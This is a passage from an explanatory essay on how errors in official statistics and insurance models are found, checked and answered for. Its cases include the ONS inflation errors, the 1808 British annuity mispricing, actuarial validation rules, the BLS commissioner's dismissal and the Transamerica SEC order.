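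While the producer price index was suspended, a different error affected published consumer price inflation. *UK car tax error overstated inflation by 10 basis points, ONS says* (Reuters, 2025) reported that the government had supplied ONS with car tax data that overstated the number of vehicles paying first-year rates. On 21 May, ONS published inflation of 3.5% for April 2025, when the correct figure was 3.4%. It announced the error on 5 June.

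A comparison with the previous month would have shown a sharp rise in car tax, but a rise was plausible because some rates for new petrol and diesel cars had doubled that April and owners of electric cars had begun to pay. To find the error, somebody had to check the number of vehicles as well as the change in the tax. ONS said that the fault was confined to one dataset and that it was reviewing its checks on external data.

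### What outside users noticed

Jarvis, Coale and Stephan, and Alexander and colleagues examined figures much more detailed than national totals, and they knew what patterns to expect. The number of residents recorded as "insane" can't exceed a town's population. As age increases, widowers should become more common and women should increasingly outnumber men. An office can build these expectations into its own checks. Alexander and colleagues suggest charting basic figures by single year of age and looking for unexpected peaks and troughs. This would probably have revealed the teenage widowers too.

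Outside users can prove that a published figure is wrong only if the office publishes enough detail. If the 1840 census had printed only state totals, Jarvis could have called Maine's rate improbable but could not have shown it was impossible. Smith also used asylum and almshouse records, which officials in Washington apparently hadn't consulted.

Even when a statistic has many users, they may not be the ones who find an error in it. The Bank of England and the Treasury were among the main users of producer prices, but an ONS analyst found that fault. Few users had any reason to recalculate the index from its parts, and the headline figures showed no impossible pattern that would have made users suspicious.

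### Revisions and corrections

When ONS published producer prices for October 2025, it also revised its September figures to show annual rises of 0.7% in the prices manufacturers paid and 3.5% in the prices they charged. That revision was routine, whereas ONS changed the July 2022 peak from 19.6% to 18.0% to correct for a faulty method.

An office that keeps a record of its revisions can use them to help find mistakes. Late data should push some figures up and others down. If nearly every revision goes the same way, the first estimates probably have a systematic fault.

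An office can also admit a mistake without correcting the published figure. ONS left consumer price inflation for April 2025 at 3.5%, in line with its revisions policy, and used the correct car tax data from May onwards. It then reported that inflation had fallen from 3.5% in April to 3.4% in May. With the correct figure for April, the rate would have been 3.4% in both months.

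## Testing and tuning insurance models against experience

Insurers can check their predictions against the claims they eventually have to pay, a check that statistics offices lack. But the evidence can arrive very late. A life annuity pays an income until somebody dies, so its full cost may not be clear for forty years. The British government began selling life annuities too cheaply in 1808 and continued until 1828, although people had been telling it since 1819 that its prices were too low.

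### The annuities of 1808

Under the *Life Annuities Act 1808*, a buyer exchanged government stock for a yearly income that lasted as long as a chosen person, the nominee, lived. A schedule to the act gave the income for every £100 of stock. The rates were the same for men and women and came from the Northampton table, which used deaths in that town. Rothschild (2007) explains in *Adverse Selection in Annuity Markets* that people thought the table reflected average mortality, and that the original prices included a 2% margin.

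The table made lives look too short. This suited the Equitable, which used the same table to price life insurance. If customers live for 12 more years instead of the expected 10, a life insurer collects two extra years of premiums before it pays. But an annuity seller who takes £1,000 and promises £100 a year will pay out £1,200, ignoring interest. An MP named Monck told Parliament that "whatever was gain to the Insurance office was loss to the country" (Hansard, *HC Deb 25 March 1828 vol 18 cc1344-7*).

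Moses Wing, a member of the public, wrote to the Chancellor of the Exchequer about the error in May 1819. According to Hansard for 24 April 1828, he calculated losses of 8% to 24% on different annuities. At some rates, the loss came to £2,691,200 on £12 million of stock, or about 22%. The Chancellor replied that he didn't think a change was expedient and that new tables would be very difficult to compute.

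John Finlaison, who later produced the new tables, gave a similar warning that year. Rothschild writes that Parliament commissioned Finlaison in 1823. But Lord Bexley, who had been Chancellor in 1819, told the Lords that he had directed Finlaison to investigate when he first raised the problem (Hansard, 22 April 1828). Lord Goderich, a later Chancellor, said he had employed Finlaison at public expense, which may have begun in 1823. Finlaison had still not reported in January 1828.

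Goderich defended the wait by saying he didn't want to go to Parliament with "piece-meal information". Lord Althorp, an opposition MP, had already answered this argument in the Commons. He pointed out that the government could have stopped selling annuities until the tables were ready, and that insurance offices had all changed their own calculations at about the time of the warnings (Hansard for 24 March 1828). Althorp seems right, because good evidence of a loss was enough to justify stopping sales at the old price, even before the government had the new table it needed to set a new one.

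### How much the government lost

Parliament never agreed on the size of the loss. Hansard for 12 March 1828 has Althorp giving one version of Finlaison's estimate, and he gave a very different one two weeks later:

| Date in 1828 | Loss as stated in Parliament |
|---|---|
| 12 March | £8,000 a week, and £95,000 in the last three months |
| 24 March | £8,000 a week, or about £400,000 a year |
| 25 March | £95,000 a year, or about £8,000 a month |
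| 22 April | £8,000 a week |

£95,000 is about £7,300 a week over 13 weeks, or about £7,900 a month over 12 months. Both versions are roughly self-consistent, but the first makes the yearly loss about four times as large. Althorp offered the smaller figure to correct exaggerations by other speakers. Yet in the same speech he described £95,000 as the amount added between a calculation for 5 January and one for 5 April, three months later.

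Finlaison was estimating how much less of the national debt the government would have paid off after sixty years, assuming interest at 4.5%. At that rate, £1 grows to about £14 in sixty years, so if the £95,000 was an amount sixty years in the future, it was worth only about £6,800 in 1828.

William Huskisson, a minister, thought a loss of £400,000 a year absurd because all the annuities together paid only £640,000 a year. Another MP replied that Huskisson had confused capital with interest. The £400,000 was a loss of capital, so it could not be compared directly with a yearly payment.

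The loss on annuities sold in the first year of the scheme was less disputed. Finlaison had compared what the cancelled stock would have earned with what the buyers had received, and speakers in three debates put the difference at between £10,579 and £10,750. The loss was still rising because many of those nominees were alive.

### The new table and the new buyers

Finlaison's data cover 6,892 annuities sold by the start of 1826, when 77.5% of the nominees were still alive. Rothschild used the data to estimate that, across all the nominees, men would live on average 0.63 years longer than the Northampton table predicted, and women 1.53 years longer. The true differences were probably larger, because Rothschild assumed that those still alive would die at the Northampton rates.

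Part of the error came from setting the same price for male and female nominees. About 70% of the nominees were women, who tend to live longer. The MP Alexander Baring had noticed the imbalance in the list of annuities and took it as a sign that buyers knew they were getting a bargain. Mortality had also changed. John Herries, a former Chancellor, told the Commons that the yearly death rate in Great Britain had fallen from one person in 40 to one in 56 over forty years.

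Parliament repealed the power to sell the annuities in 1828, and sales resumed in 1829 with Finlaison's tables, which had separate rates for men and women. These fitted the early nominees almost perfectly, with a difference in average age at death of less than 0.01 years. They didn't fit the people nominated later:

| Nominees | Average age at death predicted by Finlaison's tables | Rothschild's estimate from their actual deaths |
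|---|---|---|
| Men, 1808 to 1850, excluding known speculation after 1828 | 73.79 | 74.78 |
| Women, 1808 to 1850 | 76.23 | 76.56 |
| Men aged 59 to 64, chosen by speculators | 74.84 | 77.72 |
| Men aged 73 to 84, chosen by speculators | 83.40 | 84.72 |
| Men aged 85 to 92, chosen by speculators | 89.88 | 91.62 |

The top two rows include the early nominees, whom the tables fitted, so they understate the error for later ones.

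A buyer could take out an annuity on anybody's life, and speculators looked for very healthy old men to nominate. For £100 the government paid £62 a year on a man of 90, so the buyer recovered the £100 if the man survived about 15 months. The oldest group lived 94% longer after purchase than the tables predicted. Finlaison's data included hardly any nominees who were over 75 at purchase, so his rates for very old people came from those nominated when younger. Those rates could be accurate for an ordinary man of 90 but badly wrong for one a speculator had picked for his health. Financial History (2025) reports that the government tightened the rules from time to time but investors kept finding ways to profit.

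Economists call this adverse selection, where the people who find a price attractive are the ones who cost the seller most. In the worst case, each price rise drives away the cheaper customers and makes another necessary, until hardly anyone buys. Rothschild tentatively thinks this market would have survived. Women in the later group lived only about four months longer than predicted, and annual sales on women's lives fell only from about 268 to 241 after the price rose.

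### Actual deaths against expected deaths

Insurers now make this kind of comparison with a simple ratio, often called A/E:

A/E = actual deaths / expected deaths

An insurer calculates expected deaths by adding up each customer's probability of dying in the period. If 50,000 customers each have a 1% probability, it expects 500 deaths. If 545 die, the ratio of actual to expected deaths is 545/500, or 1.09, so deaths were 9% higher than expected. A life insurer loses money when the ratio is above 1, and an annuity seller loses money when it is below 1. The same ratio works for car accidents or the cost of claims.

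The 45 extra deaths might be chance. If deaths are independent, the number in a year typically varies by about the square root of the expected number, which here is √500, or about 22. An excess of 45 is about twice that, which would be unusual but not extraordinary if the table were right.

Actuaries, the specialists who calculate insurance risks, therefore often move only part of the way towards their own experience. The weight they give it is called its credibility. One common rule gives full weight once the number of deaths, n, is large enough to be within 5% of its long-run average 90% of the time. Since 90% of results fall within 1.645 × √n of the average:

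1.645 × √n = 0.05 × n

n = (1.645 / 0.05)² ≈ 1,082

With fewer deaths, the weight is the square root of the share of 1,082 that the insurer has. For 545 deaths it is √(545/1,082), or 0.71. The old table gets the remaining 0.29:

0.71 × 1.09 + 0.29 × 1.00 ≈ 1.06

The insurer raises its death rates by 6% instead of 9%. In the earlier example of a 20-year-old man with $100,000 of cover, the expected claim would rise from $102.80 to about $109.

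The 5% and the 90% are choices. If the actuary instead wants a 95% chance of being within 3% of the average, full weight requires about 4,268 deaths, and the same 545 deaths would raise the rates by only 3%. An insurer that wanted to keep its prices low could defend the stricter rule as caution, so somebody needs to set the rule before seeing the results.

*Comparison against experience*, an article of EU law reproduced by the European Insurance and Occupational Pensions Authority, requires a version of this tuning. Insurers must regularly compare their best estimates with experience. If they find a systematic deviation, they must adjust their methods or assumptions, a requirement that the Chancellor's reply to Wing would not have met.

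### When the ratio misleads

A single ratio can hide a large error in one group. The 545 deaths might break down like this:

| Age | Expected deaths | Actual deaths | A/E |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 50 | 100 | 150 | 1.50 |
| 50 and over | 400 | 395 | 0.99 |
| All | 500 | 545 | 1.09 |

Raising every rate by 6% would overcharge the older customers and still undercharge the younger ones. If older customers then left for a cheaper company, the insurer's overall ratio could get worse.

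Age groups are hard to tune separately because each has few deaths. The 150 deaths among younger customers get a weight of √(150/1,082), or 0.37, which would raise their rates by only 19%. That looks too cautious, because an excess of 50 deaths is five times the usual chance variation for a group with 100 expected. The credibility rule measures only how precisely the insurer knows the new rate, so an actuary has to judge separately how likely the old rate is to be wrong.

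Late reports can make bad results look good, as they can in early counts of US overdose deaths. If families have reported only 90% of the 545 deaths when the insurer calculates the ratio, it counts about 490 and gets 0.98. If it lowered its prices on that evidence, it would move them in the wrong direction. The insurer should wait or add an estimate of the missing reports, and it can later check that estimate against the final number.

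Experience also comes from a particular period. In the 1828 debate, the MP Joseph Hume warned that the previous thirty years had been free of serious epidemics but that another could come. A mortality table based only on those years would leave out the effect of such epidemics. Using more deaths from the same years would make its rates more precise but no more suitable for a year with an epidemic.

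Using data for the whole country, as Farr did, doesn't necessarily help either, because people who buy annuities tend to be healthier than average.

### Counting every policy

The ratio is also accurate only if the records are complete. If an insurer loses a tenth of its policy records but still counts every death, its expected deaths fall from 500 to 450, and the ratio rises from 1.09 to 1.21 even though no more customers have died.

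Life insurers began using punched cards soon after the Census Bureau did. An insurer could check the cards by having a second operator retype each one, and it could also compare them with its accounts. Suppose the ledger shows total premiums of $31,460 for a batch of policies, but the machine's total from the cards is $31,433. The $27 difference means there is an error. Swapping two neighbouring digits always changes a number by a multiple of nine, so a clerk could start by looking for a $52 premium punched as $25.

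A total like this catches missing and duplicated cards, which retyping each card can't do. But it misses errors that cancel out, as well as a wrong age on a card with the right premium. To catch wrong ages, clerks can add up the ages on the original forms and on the cards. The sum has no meaning in itself, but it should be the same for both.

Computers could check some of their own arithmetic. UNIVAC I, which large life insurers were among the first companies to buy, had duplicate circuits for important operations and stopped if their results differed. Babbage had wanted his locks to stop the difference engine in a similar way. Duplicate circuits could catch a failed component but not a wrong instruction, which both would carry out in the same way. An insurer could look for wrong instructions by running the same policies through the old and new systems, much as ONS later did with death records,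 but this would miss any mistake the programmers had copied from the old system.

Versions of these checks appear in the Actuarial Standards Board's *Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 56*, which has applied to actuaries' work with models in the United States since October 2020. It suggests reconciling a model's inputs with their source, checking formulas and references to tables, and reconciling each result with earlier ones. For example, an insurer might explain the change in its estimate of future claims like this:

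| | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Last year | $100 million |
| New policies | +$12 million |
| Claims paid and policies that ended | −$9 million |
| New death rates | +$4 million |
| Unexplained | +$6 million |
| This year | $113 million |

The unexplained $6 million of the rise from $100 million to $113 million is the part to investigate, and the cause could be a faulty formula or a duplicated file. A reviewer who saw only the total rise might accept it as ordinary growth. Like other comparisons with the previous year, this check misses a fault that affected both years.

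### Validation by people who did not build the model

Model validation means testing by people who didn't build the model, before and during its use. The EU's validation rules are part of Solvency II, its regime for keeping insurers able to pay claims. They apply to an "internal model", which an insurer uses to work out how much capital it must hold to cover losses in all but the worst 1 in 200 years.

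The US standard covers a much wider range of work, including pricing, pensions and financial planning, whenever somebody's reliance on the result matters. It is also less demanding:

| Check | EU rules for internal models | US actuarial standard |
|---|---|---|
| Review by people independent of the builders | Required | Actuary "may consider" it |
| Comparison with actual results | At least once a year, where data are reasonably available | One of several possible tests |
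| Changing key assumptions to see the effect | Required | One of several possible tests |
| Comparison with another model | Not among the listed tests | Suggested where appropriate |
| Explaining profits and losses by cause | At least once a year | Not among the listed tests |

The US standard requires actuaries to validate a model's results, but it lets them choose tests to suit the purpose and weigh the cost against the reduction in risk. This is sensible for a small spreadsheet, but when a model sets prices for millions of people, it leaves a lot to the judgement of an actuary who may have built the model.

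EIOPA's *Model validation process* says that validators must be free from the influence of those who develop and run the model. The insurer has to consider whom employee validators report to, and how outside validators are paid and what other work they do for it. It must also name the person responsible for each test and decide in advance what happens if a test finds a problem. The 1828 debates show why deciding in advance is useful, since Finlaison had found the problem but nobody had decided how much evidence would stop the sales.

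Actuaries use the term back-testing for comparing a model's results with experience. EIOPA's *Validation tools* requires it for individual results as well as totals. Insurers have to find the reason for any significant divergence, but the rule sets no numerical threshold for "significant".

Back-testing works well for ordinary years but badly for disasters. Suppose an insurer believes it holds enough capital for a 1-in-200-year loss, but the real chance of a larger loss in any year is 1 in 50. The insurer would still have a 67% chance (0.98<sup>20</sup>) of getting through 20 years without such a loss, and so without any sign that its model had understated the risk by a factor of four. EIOPA's *Validation standards* therefore requires insurers to test the whole range of predicted results, and to use other new information as well as their own losses. If losses that the model predicts once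 in five years keep happening every second year, its estimate of the 1-in-200-year loss is probably wrong too.

**Sensitivity tests** show how much a wrong assumption would cost. Suppose an insurer pays £10,000 a year to each of 1,000 people and expects them to live for another 15 years on average. Ignoring interest, the cost is £150 million. If they live 1.5 years longer, which is about the error for women under the 1808 act, the cost rises by £15 million. The test can also expose a programming fault, because a model in which longer lives make annuities cheaper must be wrong. But it doesn't show whether people will live 1.5 years longer.

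Changing one assumption at a time can miss a combined error. The US standard warns that several assumptions may each look reasonable but together produce an unreasonable result. If five assumptions each lower the estimated cost by 3%, together they lower it by about 14%.

The EU rules add two tests. Insurers have to repeat the calculation with the same data to see whether the answer is stable. This matters for models that simulate thousands of possible years, because only about 50 of 10,000 simulated years are worse than the 1-in-200 level, and a new set of random numbers gives a different 50. Insurers also have to identify the most likely events that could put them out of business, which may reveal a danger that no one had included in the model.

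An actuary can check a complicated model against a rough calculation. With 10,000 policies averaging $100,000 and an average death rate of 0.2%, expected claims are $2 million. If the main model gives $2.6 million, there may be a good reason, such as older customers holding larger policies, but someone should be able to explain the difference. Agreement means little if both calculations use the same wrong data. For example, a clerk who checked the 1808 annuity rates by hand would have confirmed them if he used the same faulty Northampton table.

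**Explaining profit and loss.** The European Union's *Profit and loss attribution* (2009) requires insurers to review the sources of their profits and losses at least once a year for each major business unit, and to show how the risks in the model explain them. Suppose an insurer expected a profit of £10 million and made £4 million:

| | Effect on profit |
|---|---|
| Expected profit | £10 million |
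| More deaths than expected | −£2 million |
| Better investment returns | +£3 million |
| Higher expenses | −£1 million |
| Unexplained | −£6 million |
| Actual profit | £4 million |

The three known causes cancel out, so the whole shortfall is unexplained, and the model may be leaving out a risk. The breakdown is also useful when profit is exactly as expected, because good investment returns can hide years of underpriced insurance. But the breakdown depends on honest accounts. Finlaison complained that somebody had inserted three columns into the annuity accounts prepared for Parliament, which produced a completely misleading balance.

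EIOPA's *Documentation standards* requires insurers to write down any circumstances in which their model does not work effectively. Finlaison's rates for people over 75 came from nominees who had bought annuities when much younger, and speculators took advantage of that difference. A written note of it would have warned the government.

### When the model learns from past claims

In a traditional pricing model, an actuary chooses the factors and the general form of the formula. A machine-learning program can find far more combinations of factors in past claims, such as a higher cost for young drivers with a certain car in a certain area. Some of these patterns will be due to chance. If three such drivers happened to have expensive crashes, the program may rate the whole group as high-risk.

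This is overfitting, which the US standard defines as fitting the original data so closely that predictions for other data become materially less accurate. Modelers usually test for it by setting aside some claims, called hold-out data, while building the model. If the A/E ratio is 1.00 on the claims used for training and 1.12 on the rest, the model has learned patterns that don't carry over to other claims. The Actuarial Standards Board added hold-out data to its list of tests only in the final version of the standard, which it adopted in December 2019 after four public drafts.

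An overall ratio is not enough here either. Suppose an insurer tests a model on 3,000 drivers it has held back:

| Predicted cost per driver | Drivers | Predicted claims | Actual claims | A/E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £300 | 1,000 | £300,000 | £360,000 | 1.20 |
| £500 | 1,000 | £500,000 | £500,000 | 1.00 |
| £700 | 1,000 | £700,000 | £640,000 | 0.91 |
| All | 3,000 | £1,500,000 | £1,500,000 | 1.00 |

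The model predicts the total exactly but exaggerates the differences between drivers, which is typical of overfitting. Drivers who compare prices will be attracted by the low ones and put off by the high ones, even if they know nothing about the model. If the insurer sells to all 1,000 drivers in the first row, 500 in the second and 100 in the third, it expects claims of £620,000 and pays £674,000. Its ratio of actual to expected claims is then 1.09, compared with 1.00 in the test.

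An insurer therefore needs to repeat the comparison on its own policies, both in total and by predicted price. This becomes harder as a model distinguishes more groups. Under the rule for deaths, giving full credibility to each of 1,000 groups would take more than a million claims. The real requirement would be higher, because the cost of accidents varies more than the number of deaths.

If an insurer picks hold-out records at random from the same years as the training data, both sets will share the same customers, prices and economic conditions. Finlaison's tables would have passed such a test easily, because they fitted the nominees of 1808 to 1826 to within a hundredth of a year, but they failed on later nominees, who bought at different prices. Holding back the most recent year is a harder and more realistic test, though it still can't include customers who arrive only after the new prices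 take effect.

Sensitivity tests also need more work. Adding a year to a driver's age might change every price by the same percentage in a simple formula, but in a model made of many decision trees it might change nothing for one driver and add £200 for another. Testers have to try the change on many kinds of customer, and an odd result may be a fault or a real pattern. The EU's test of repeating a calculation with the same data is also useful for pricing models, although the rule covers capital models. Training a pricing model twice from different random starting points might leave the total unchanged but give some customers noticeably different prices.

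Insurers often buy models from other companies, which may not reveal how the models work. The US standard allows an actuary to rely on such a model but requires the actuary to disclose the extent of that reliance. The actuary should also make a reasonable attempt to understand the model's original purpose, general operation, main sensitivities, strengths and limits. An insurer that can't see inside a bought model can still compare the model's predictions with claims, which may be the best evidence available.

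Regulators are still working out what to ask about these systems. US state regulators planned to pilot a tool in 2026 for collecting information on insurers' use of AI, according to JD Supra's *NAIC Fall Meeting Lineup*. The information would show where insurers use machine learning, but they would still have to wait for the claims to judge whether a particular model's prices are right. That may take months for car damage and could take until the 2060s for an annuity sold this year.

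## Who answers for an error

By the time an error comes to light, the people who made it may have retired. Statistics offices and insurers both have rules that try to settle in advance who will answer for it, but the rules differ:

| | Official statistics | Insurance |
|---|---|---|
| Who is named in advance? | The head of the office or a chief statistician | The board, and the actuary who signs an opinion |
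| What do they have to disclose? | Errors in published figures, to everybody | Mostly the insurer's finances and methods, to its regulator |
| Who investigates? | A statistics regulator in some countries, otherwise auditors, outside reviewers or legislators | Regulators and professional bodies |
| What can follow? | A corrected figure, loss of official accreditation, sometimes a lost job | Refunds, fines and professional discipline |

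A customer who paid too much may get money back. Someone who relied on a wrong statistic usually gets only the right one.

### Names in the statistical codes

Under the United Nations' Fundamental Principles, statistics offices should choose their methods on professional grounds and publish information about their sources and methods. None of the ten principles names a person who must answer for an error or sets a penalty.

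The European rules come closer to specifying who is responsible for an error. *On the Interplay of Legal Requirements, Quality Aspects and Ethical Risks* (Dumpert, 2025) cites a European quality framework that gives a statistical office's managers sole responsibility for its methods, standards and procedures. The European Statistics Code of Practice requires offices to correct published errors as early as possible and to publicise them.

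The UK Statistics Authority's *Code of Practice for Statistics 3.0* took effect in October 2025. The new edition now requires producers of official statistics to publish a statement of how they comply, and it defines the authority of each chief statistician more clearly. It also calls on the leaders of organisations to heed their analysts' independent advice.

Statisticians at the culture department are accountable to its Chief Statistician, according to the DCMS *Statement of Code compliance*. The Home Office's *Statement of compliance with the code of practice for statistics* (2026) says that its Head of Profession for Statistics decides how to deal with published errors, consulting the National Statistician where appropriate. The science department's policy, DSIT (2026), quotes the code's requirement to release corrections "transparently and as soon as possible", and to be clear about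 the nature and scale of the change.

Deciding how to correct a figure is a narrower duty than answering for why it was wrong. The regulator's best-known penalty, suspending a statistic's accredited status, also applies to the statistic rather than to a person.

### The actuary's signature and the board

Accountability is more personal in insurance. In the United States, an insurer's annual statement to regulators includes an actuary's signed opinion on its reserves, the money set aside for future claims. The insurer's board appoints the actuary. For car, home and similar insurance, the actuary can call the reserves reasonable, too low or too high. The actuary can also exclude an item that can't be judged, or decline to give an opinion.

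If the board replaces the actuary, the insurer has to tell its state regulator within five business days. It then has to report any disagreements with the former actuary from the previous two years. This makes it harder to quietly replace an actuary for giving an unwelcome answer.

The opinion covers the total reserves and doesn't certify each customer's price. An insurer could overcharge one group of drivers by 30% and still receive a clean opinion, because overcharging doesn't make its reserves too low.

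An actuary who signs carelessly can also face professional discipline. In the United States, the Actuarial Board for Counseling and Discipline investigates complaints and recommends a penalty, and the actuary's professional organisation decides whether to impose it. The most severe penalty is expulsion. The Actuarial Association of Europe's *AAE Note on EIOPA's Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) argues that codes of conduct and disciplinary oversight equip actuaries to help govern AI. The association represents actuaries and has an interest in making this argument, but a data scientist who builds the same pricing model may indeed belong to no body that could discipline them.

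EIOPA's *Opinion on AI Governance and Risk Management* (2025) makes an insurer's board members responsible for the company's overall use of AI. EIOPA also expects them to know enough about how the company uses AI and what could go wrong. An insurer can pay another firm to carry out some of the oversight or buy an AI system from a supplier, but it remains responsible in both cases.

### The Devereux review

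The errors in Britain's economic statistics led to a review of the Office for National Statistics (ONS). Sir Robert Devereux, a former senior civil servant, held more than 65 interviews, covering most of ONS's senior staff, and met another 150 staff in groups. Devereux (2025), *Independent Review by Sir Robert Devereux KCB, June 2025*, concluded that most of the well-publicised problems came from ONS's own performance. He called the failures the "almost inevitable consequence" of choices made at the top over several years.

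His examples trace faults in the figures to decisions about money and staff. Before an error appeared in the trade statistics, staff had reported the software as a quality risk, but nobody acted in time. The producer price system used an older programming language that was harder to document, which helped the mismatch between the agreed method and the code go unnoticed.

The Labour Force Survey suffered from a budget decision elsewhere in ONS. ONS let some teams plan to spend more than their 2022–23 budgets, expecting them not to spend it all. They did spend it all, so ONS cut budgets across the organisation, including those of social surveys, which had not been part of the plan. With fewer interviewers, it then dropped the extra sample it had added during the pandemic. The survey failed almost immediately, which no check on individual answers could have prevented, and ONS suspended the series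 in October 2023.

Devereux also found that some leaders had dismissed warnings by saying that the people who raised them lacked accountability. He thought this accusation was unfounded. Those people were trying to be accountable by reporting the risks. Many experienced leaders had chosen to leave.

Several bodies could have intervened. The board of the UK Statistics Authority oversees both the National Statistician, who then ran ONS, and the statistics regulator. The board relies partly on ONS for accurate information about ONS's performance. The head of the Cabinet Office was in practice the National Statistician's line manager. Devereux wrote that, with hindsight, stronger, earlier intervention might have brought the change of direction sooner.

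His review placed responsibility at the top of ONS without singling out an individual. The National Statistician, Sir Ian Diamond, retired through ill health during the review, so his departure was not a sanction. The acting National Statistician, Emma Rourke, then had to answer questions from a parliamentary committee. She told MPs that the office was having to rebuild its ability to listen to staff concerns and act on them (Dunton, 2025, *Interim ONS perm sec acknowledges culture failings*).

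Devereux's main remedy was to split the top job for a time, with one person running ONS and another serving as National Statistician. According to the Cabinet Office (2025), the UK Statistics Authority and the government accepted this and in July 2025 began looking for someone to run the office. An experienced manager may well be better at matching work to budgets. But the split could make it less clear who answers for an error like the one in producer prices, where a statistical method, old software and a stretched team all contributed.

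### The dismissal of the US labor statistics commissioner

On 1 August 2025, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its estimates of job growth in May and June by a combined 258,000 jobs. Bloomberg Government's *Trump Fires Labor Statistics Head, Prompting Concerns About Data* (2025) reported that President Trump responded by dismissing the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, the same day. The Dispatch quotes his claim that the numbers were "RIGGED" to make him and the Republicans look bad.

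The administration gave incompetence as a second reason. The White House's *BLS Has Lengthy History of Inaccuracies, Incompetence* (2025) lists technical faults, leaks of sensitive information, and repeated downward revisions, including one of 818,000 jobs for the year to March 2024. In September, BLS announced a further downward revision of 911,000 jobs for the year to March 2025. The White House's *BLS Revisions Show President Trump Was Right* (2025) called this "another blunder" and presented it as proof that the agency was broken.

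BLS makes such revisions because better data arrive later. It bases its first estimates on a survey of about 120,000 companies, then compares those estimates with the payroll records that employers submit to state unemployment tax offices every quarter (Fortune, 2025). A small percentage error in total employment can mean a large percentage error in job growth. Suppose employment rises from 158 million to 158.9 million, but the survey puts the new total at 159.8 million. The estimated total is only 0.6% too high, but the estimated growth is 1.8 million, twice the true figure.

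No evidence supported Trump's charge of rigging. In a statement reproduced in COPAFS's *Removal of BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer*, the Friends of BLS, whose co-chairs include former commissioners William Beach and Erica Groshen, pointed out that the commissioner doesn't determine the numbers and that BLS divides the work to prevent interference. The American Statistical Association's *Press Coverage BLS Commissioner Firing* adds that the commissioner doesn't see the estimates until shortly before their release. Beach, who held the post during Trump's first term, said the claim was "just not possible", according to The Indiana Lawyer's *Labor statistics agency aims to calm furor after Trump fires commissioner*.

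These arguments are weaker against the charge of incompetence. A commissioner who plays no part in producing the monthly figures can still answer for the methods and management behind them, as the leaders of ONS had to. Two large downward revisions in consecutive years also suggest that the first estimates may have had a systematic fault, which would be a good reason to investigate.

But the evidence against McEntarfer personally was weak. The Senate confirmed her in January 2024, so most of the year covered by the 818,000 revision was over before she took office. Her agency's resources were also largely outside her control. Fortune cites an American Statistical Association report which found that funding for US statistical agencies had fallen by 16% since 2009, after inflation.

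The White House had a better case on early releases. The Labor Department's independent inspector general examined three incidents from 2024. In one, BLS put consumer price data online 31 minutes early, and 72 internet service providers could access them. In another, staff gave figures from a delayed release to people who called. The auditors found that BLS had improved its controls but could do more. In these incidents, BLS failed to follow the rules on who sees the data and when, which had no bearing on whether the job figures were accurate.

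The inspector general's office told BLS only after the dismissal, in September 2025, that it would review how the agency collects, reports and revises employment data, according to PYMNTS's *Labor Department Inspector General to Review Economic Data Collection and Reporting*. If the president had waited for such a review, he would at least have had findings on whether management was at fault.

Critics also questioned whether he had the right to dismiss her. APDU (2025), an association of people who use public data, argued that disliking the data is not a lawful reason to remove a commissioner before the end of a four-year term. The statute is less protective than this suggests, since it sets the term at four years "unless sooner removed". Under the European code, by contrast, the law should specify the grounds for ending the appointment of a head of a statistics office, and these can't include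 reasons that compromise professional independence.

Punishing someone for a revision gives an office an incentive to ignore late data, which makes revisions smaller but leaves the wrong figure in place. Mutikani (2026), in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*, found no sign that BLS had done this. On 7 August 2026, hours before the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto as commissioner, BLS published its largest downward revisions to job growth since those that led to McEntarfer's firing. These revisions also show that replacing the commissioner had not removed the cause of large revisions.

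The agency had lost many experienced staff in the meantime, and by one estimate more than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. Matsumoto promised that career staff would approve any change to data or methods, and that BLS would announce it in advance and publish the supporting research. This would still keep the commissioner away from the numbers, but would give outsiders more to examine if a method turned out to be wrong.

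### The Transamerica order

The clearest case of executives paying for a faulty model involves investment products, some of them sold by insurers. In a variable annuity or variable life policy, the value of the customer's investment rises and falls with a fund. Between 2011 and 2015, Transamerica companies sold these products and ordinary mutual funds on the basis of models developed by an affiliate, Aegon USA Investment Management.

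A junior analyst with no formal training in building investment models had created them. The order by the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), as Dorsey (2018), a law firm, summarises it, gives this sequence:

- **2010:** The analyst develops the models. Nobody confirms that they are accurate before the company begins to use them.
- **2011:** An internal audit warns that the models lack controls and testing. The company launches products based on them anyway.
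- **July 2013:** The company adopts a written policy on validating models, having launched more products in the meantime.
- **Summer 2013:** Tests find more than 50 errors.
- **March 2014:** The advisers that ran the products learn of the errors. They stop using the models but don't tell investors why, and change the marketing to say that a product "may" use a model.

The companies also hid the analyst's work from customers. They named a senior officer as the portfolio manager of products that ran on the analyst's models, according to Katten's *SEC Sues Asset Managers for Using Untested, Error Filled Quantitative Investment Models* (2018). They advertised the process as "emotionless" and "model-driven". When they corrected errors in another set of models for limiting risk in volatile markets, they didn't tell investors or the fund's board.

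Four companies settled with the SEC in August 2018 without admitting or denying its findings. The SEC's *Transamerica Entities to Pay $97 Million to Investors* (2018) breaks down the total:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Repayment of gains | $53.3 million |
| Interest | $8.0 million |
| Penalty | $36.3 million |
| Total | $97.6 million |

All of this was to go to investors. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Aegon USA Investment Management, LLC, et al* (2022), they had received $93.1 million by the time the case closed in June 2024, almost nine years after the period covered by the order ended.

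The SEC also named two executives. Bradley Beman, the former global chief investment officer, paid $65,000, and Kevin Giles, the former director of new initiatives, paid $25,000. Law360's *SEC Action Brings Lessons for Quantitative Fund Managers* quotes the finding that Beman had agreed to deal with the risks in the 2011 audit report but did not. Lofchie's *Four Investment Advisers Settle SEC Charges Regarding Faulty Quantitative Investment Models* reports that Giles did not adopt suitable policies to address the same risks.

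The managers' penalties came to less than 0.1% of what the companies paid, which may be too little to deter a highly paid executive. Still, the SEC acted against people who knew about the audit and had the authority to respond. It could do so because the written warning showed what they had known and when.

The SEC was enforcing securities law, and much of its case concerned what the companies had told investors. It would not have had the same grounds to act against an insurer that used a faulty model to price car insurance. Insurance regulators would handle that case, and their rules on AI are newer.

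### What AI rules ask of insurers

EIOPA's August 2025 opinion, addressed to national regulators, explains how existing insurance law applies to AI used in areas such as claims, fraud detection and car insurance pricing. It creates no new duties. The opinion leaves out AI that assesses risks or sets prices for individuals in life and health insurance, because the EU's AI Act classes this as high-risk and has stricter rules for it (EIOPA, 2025).

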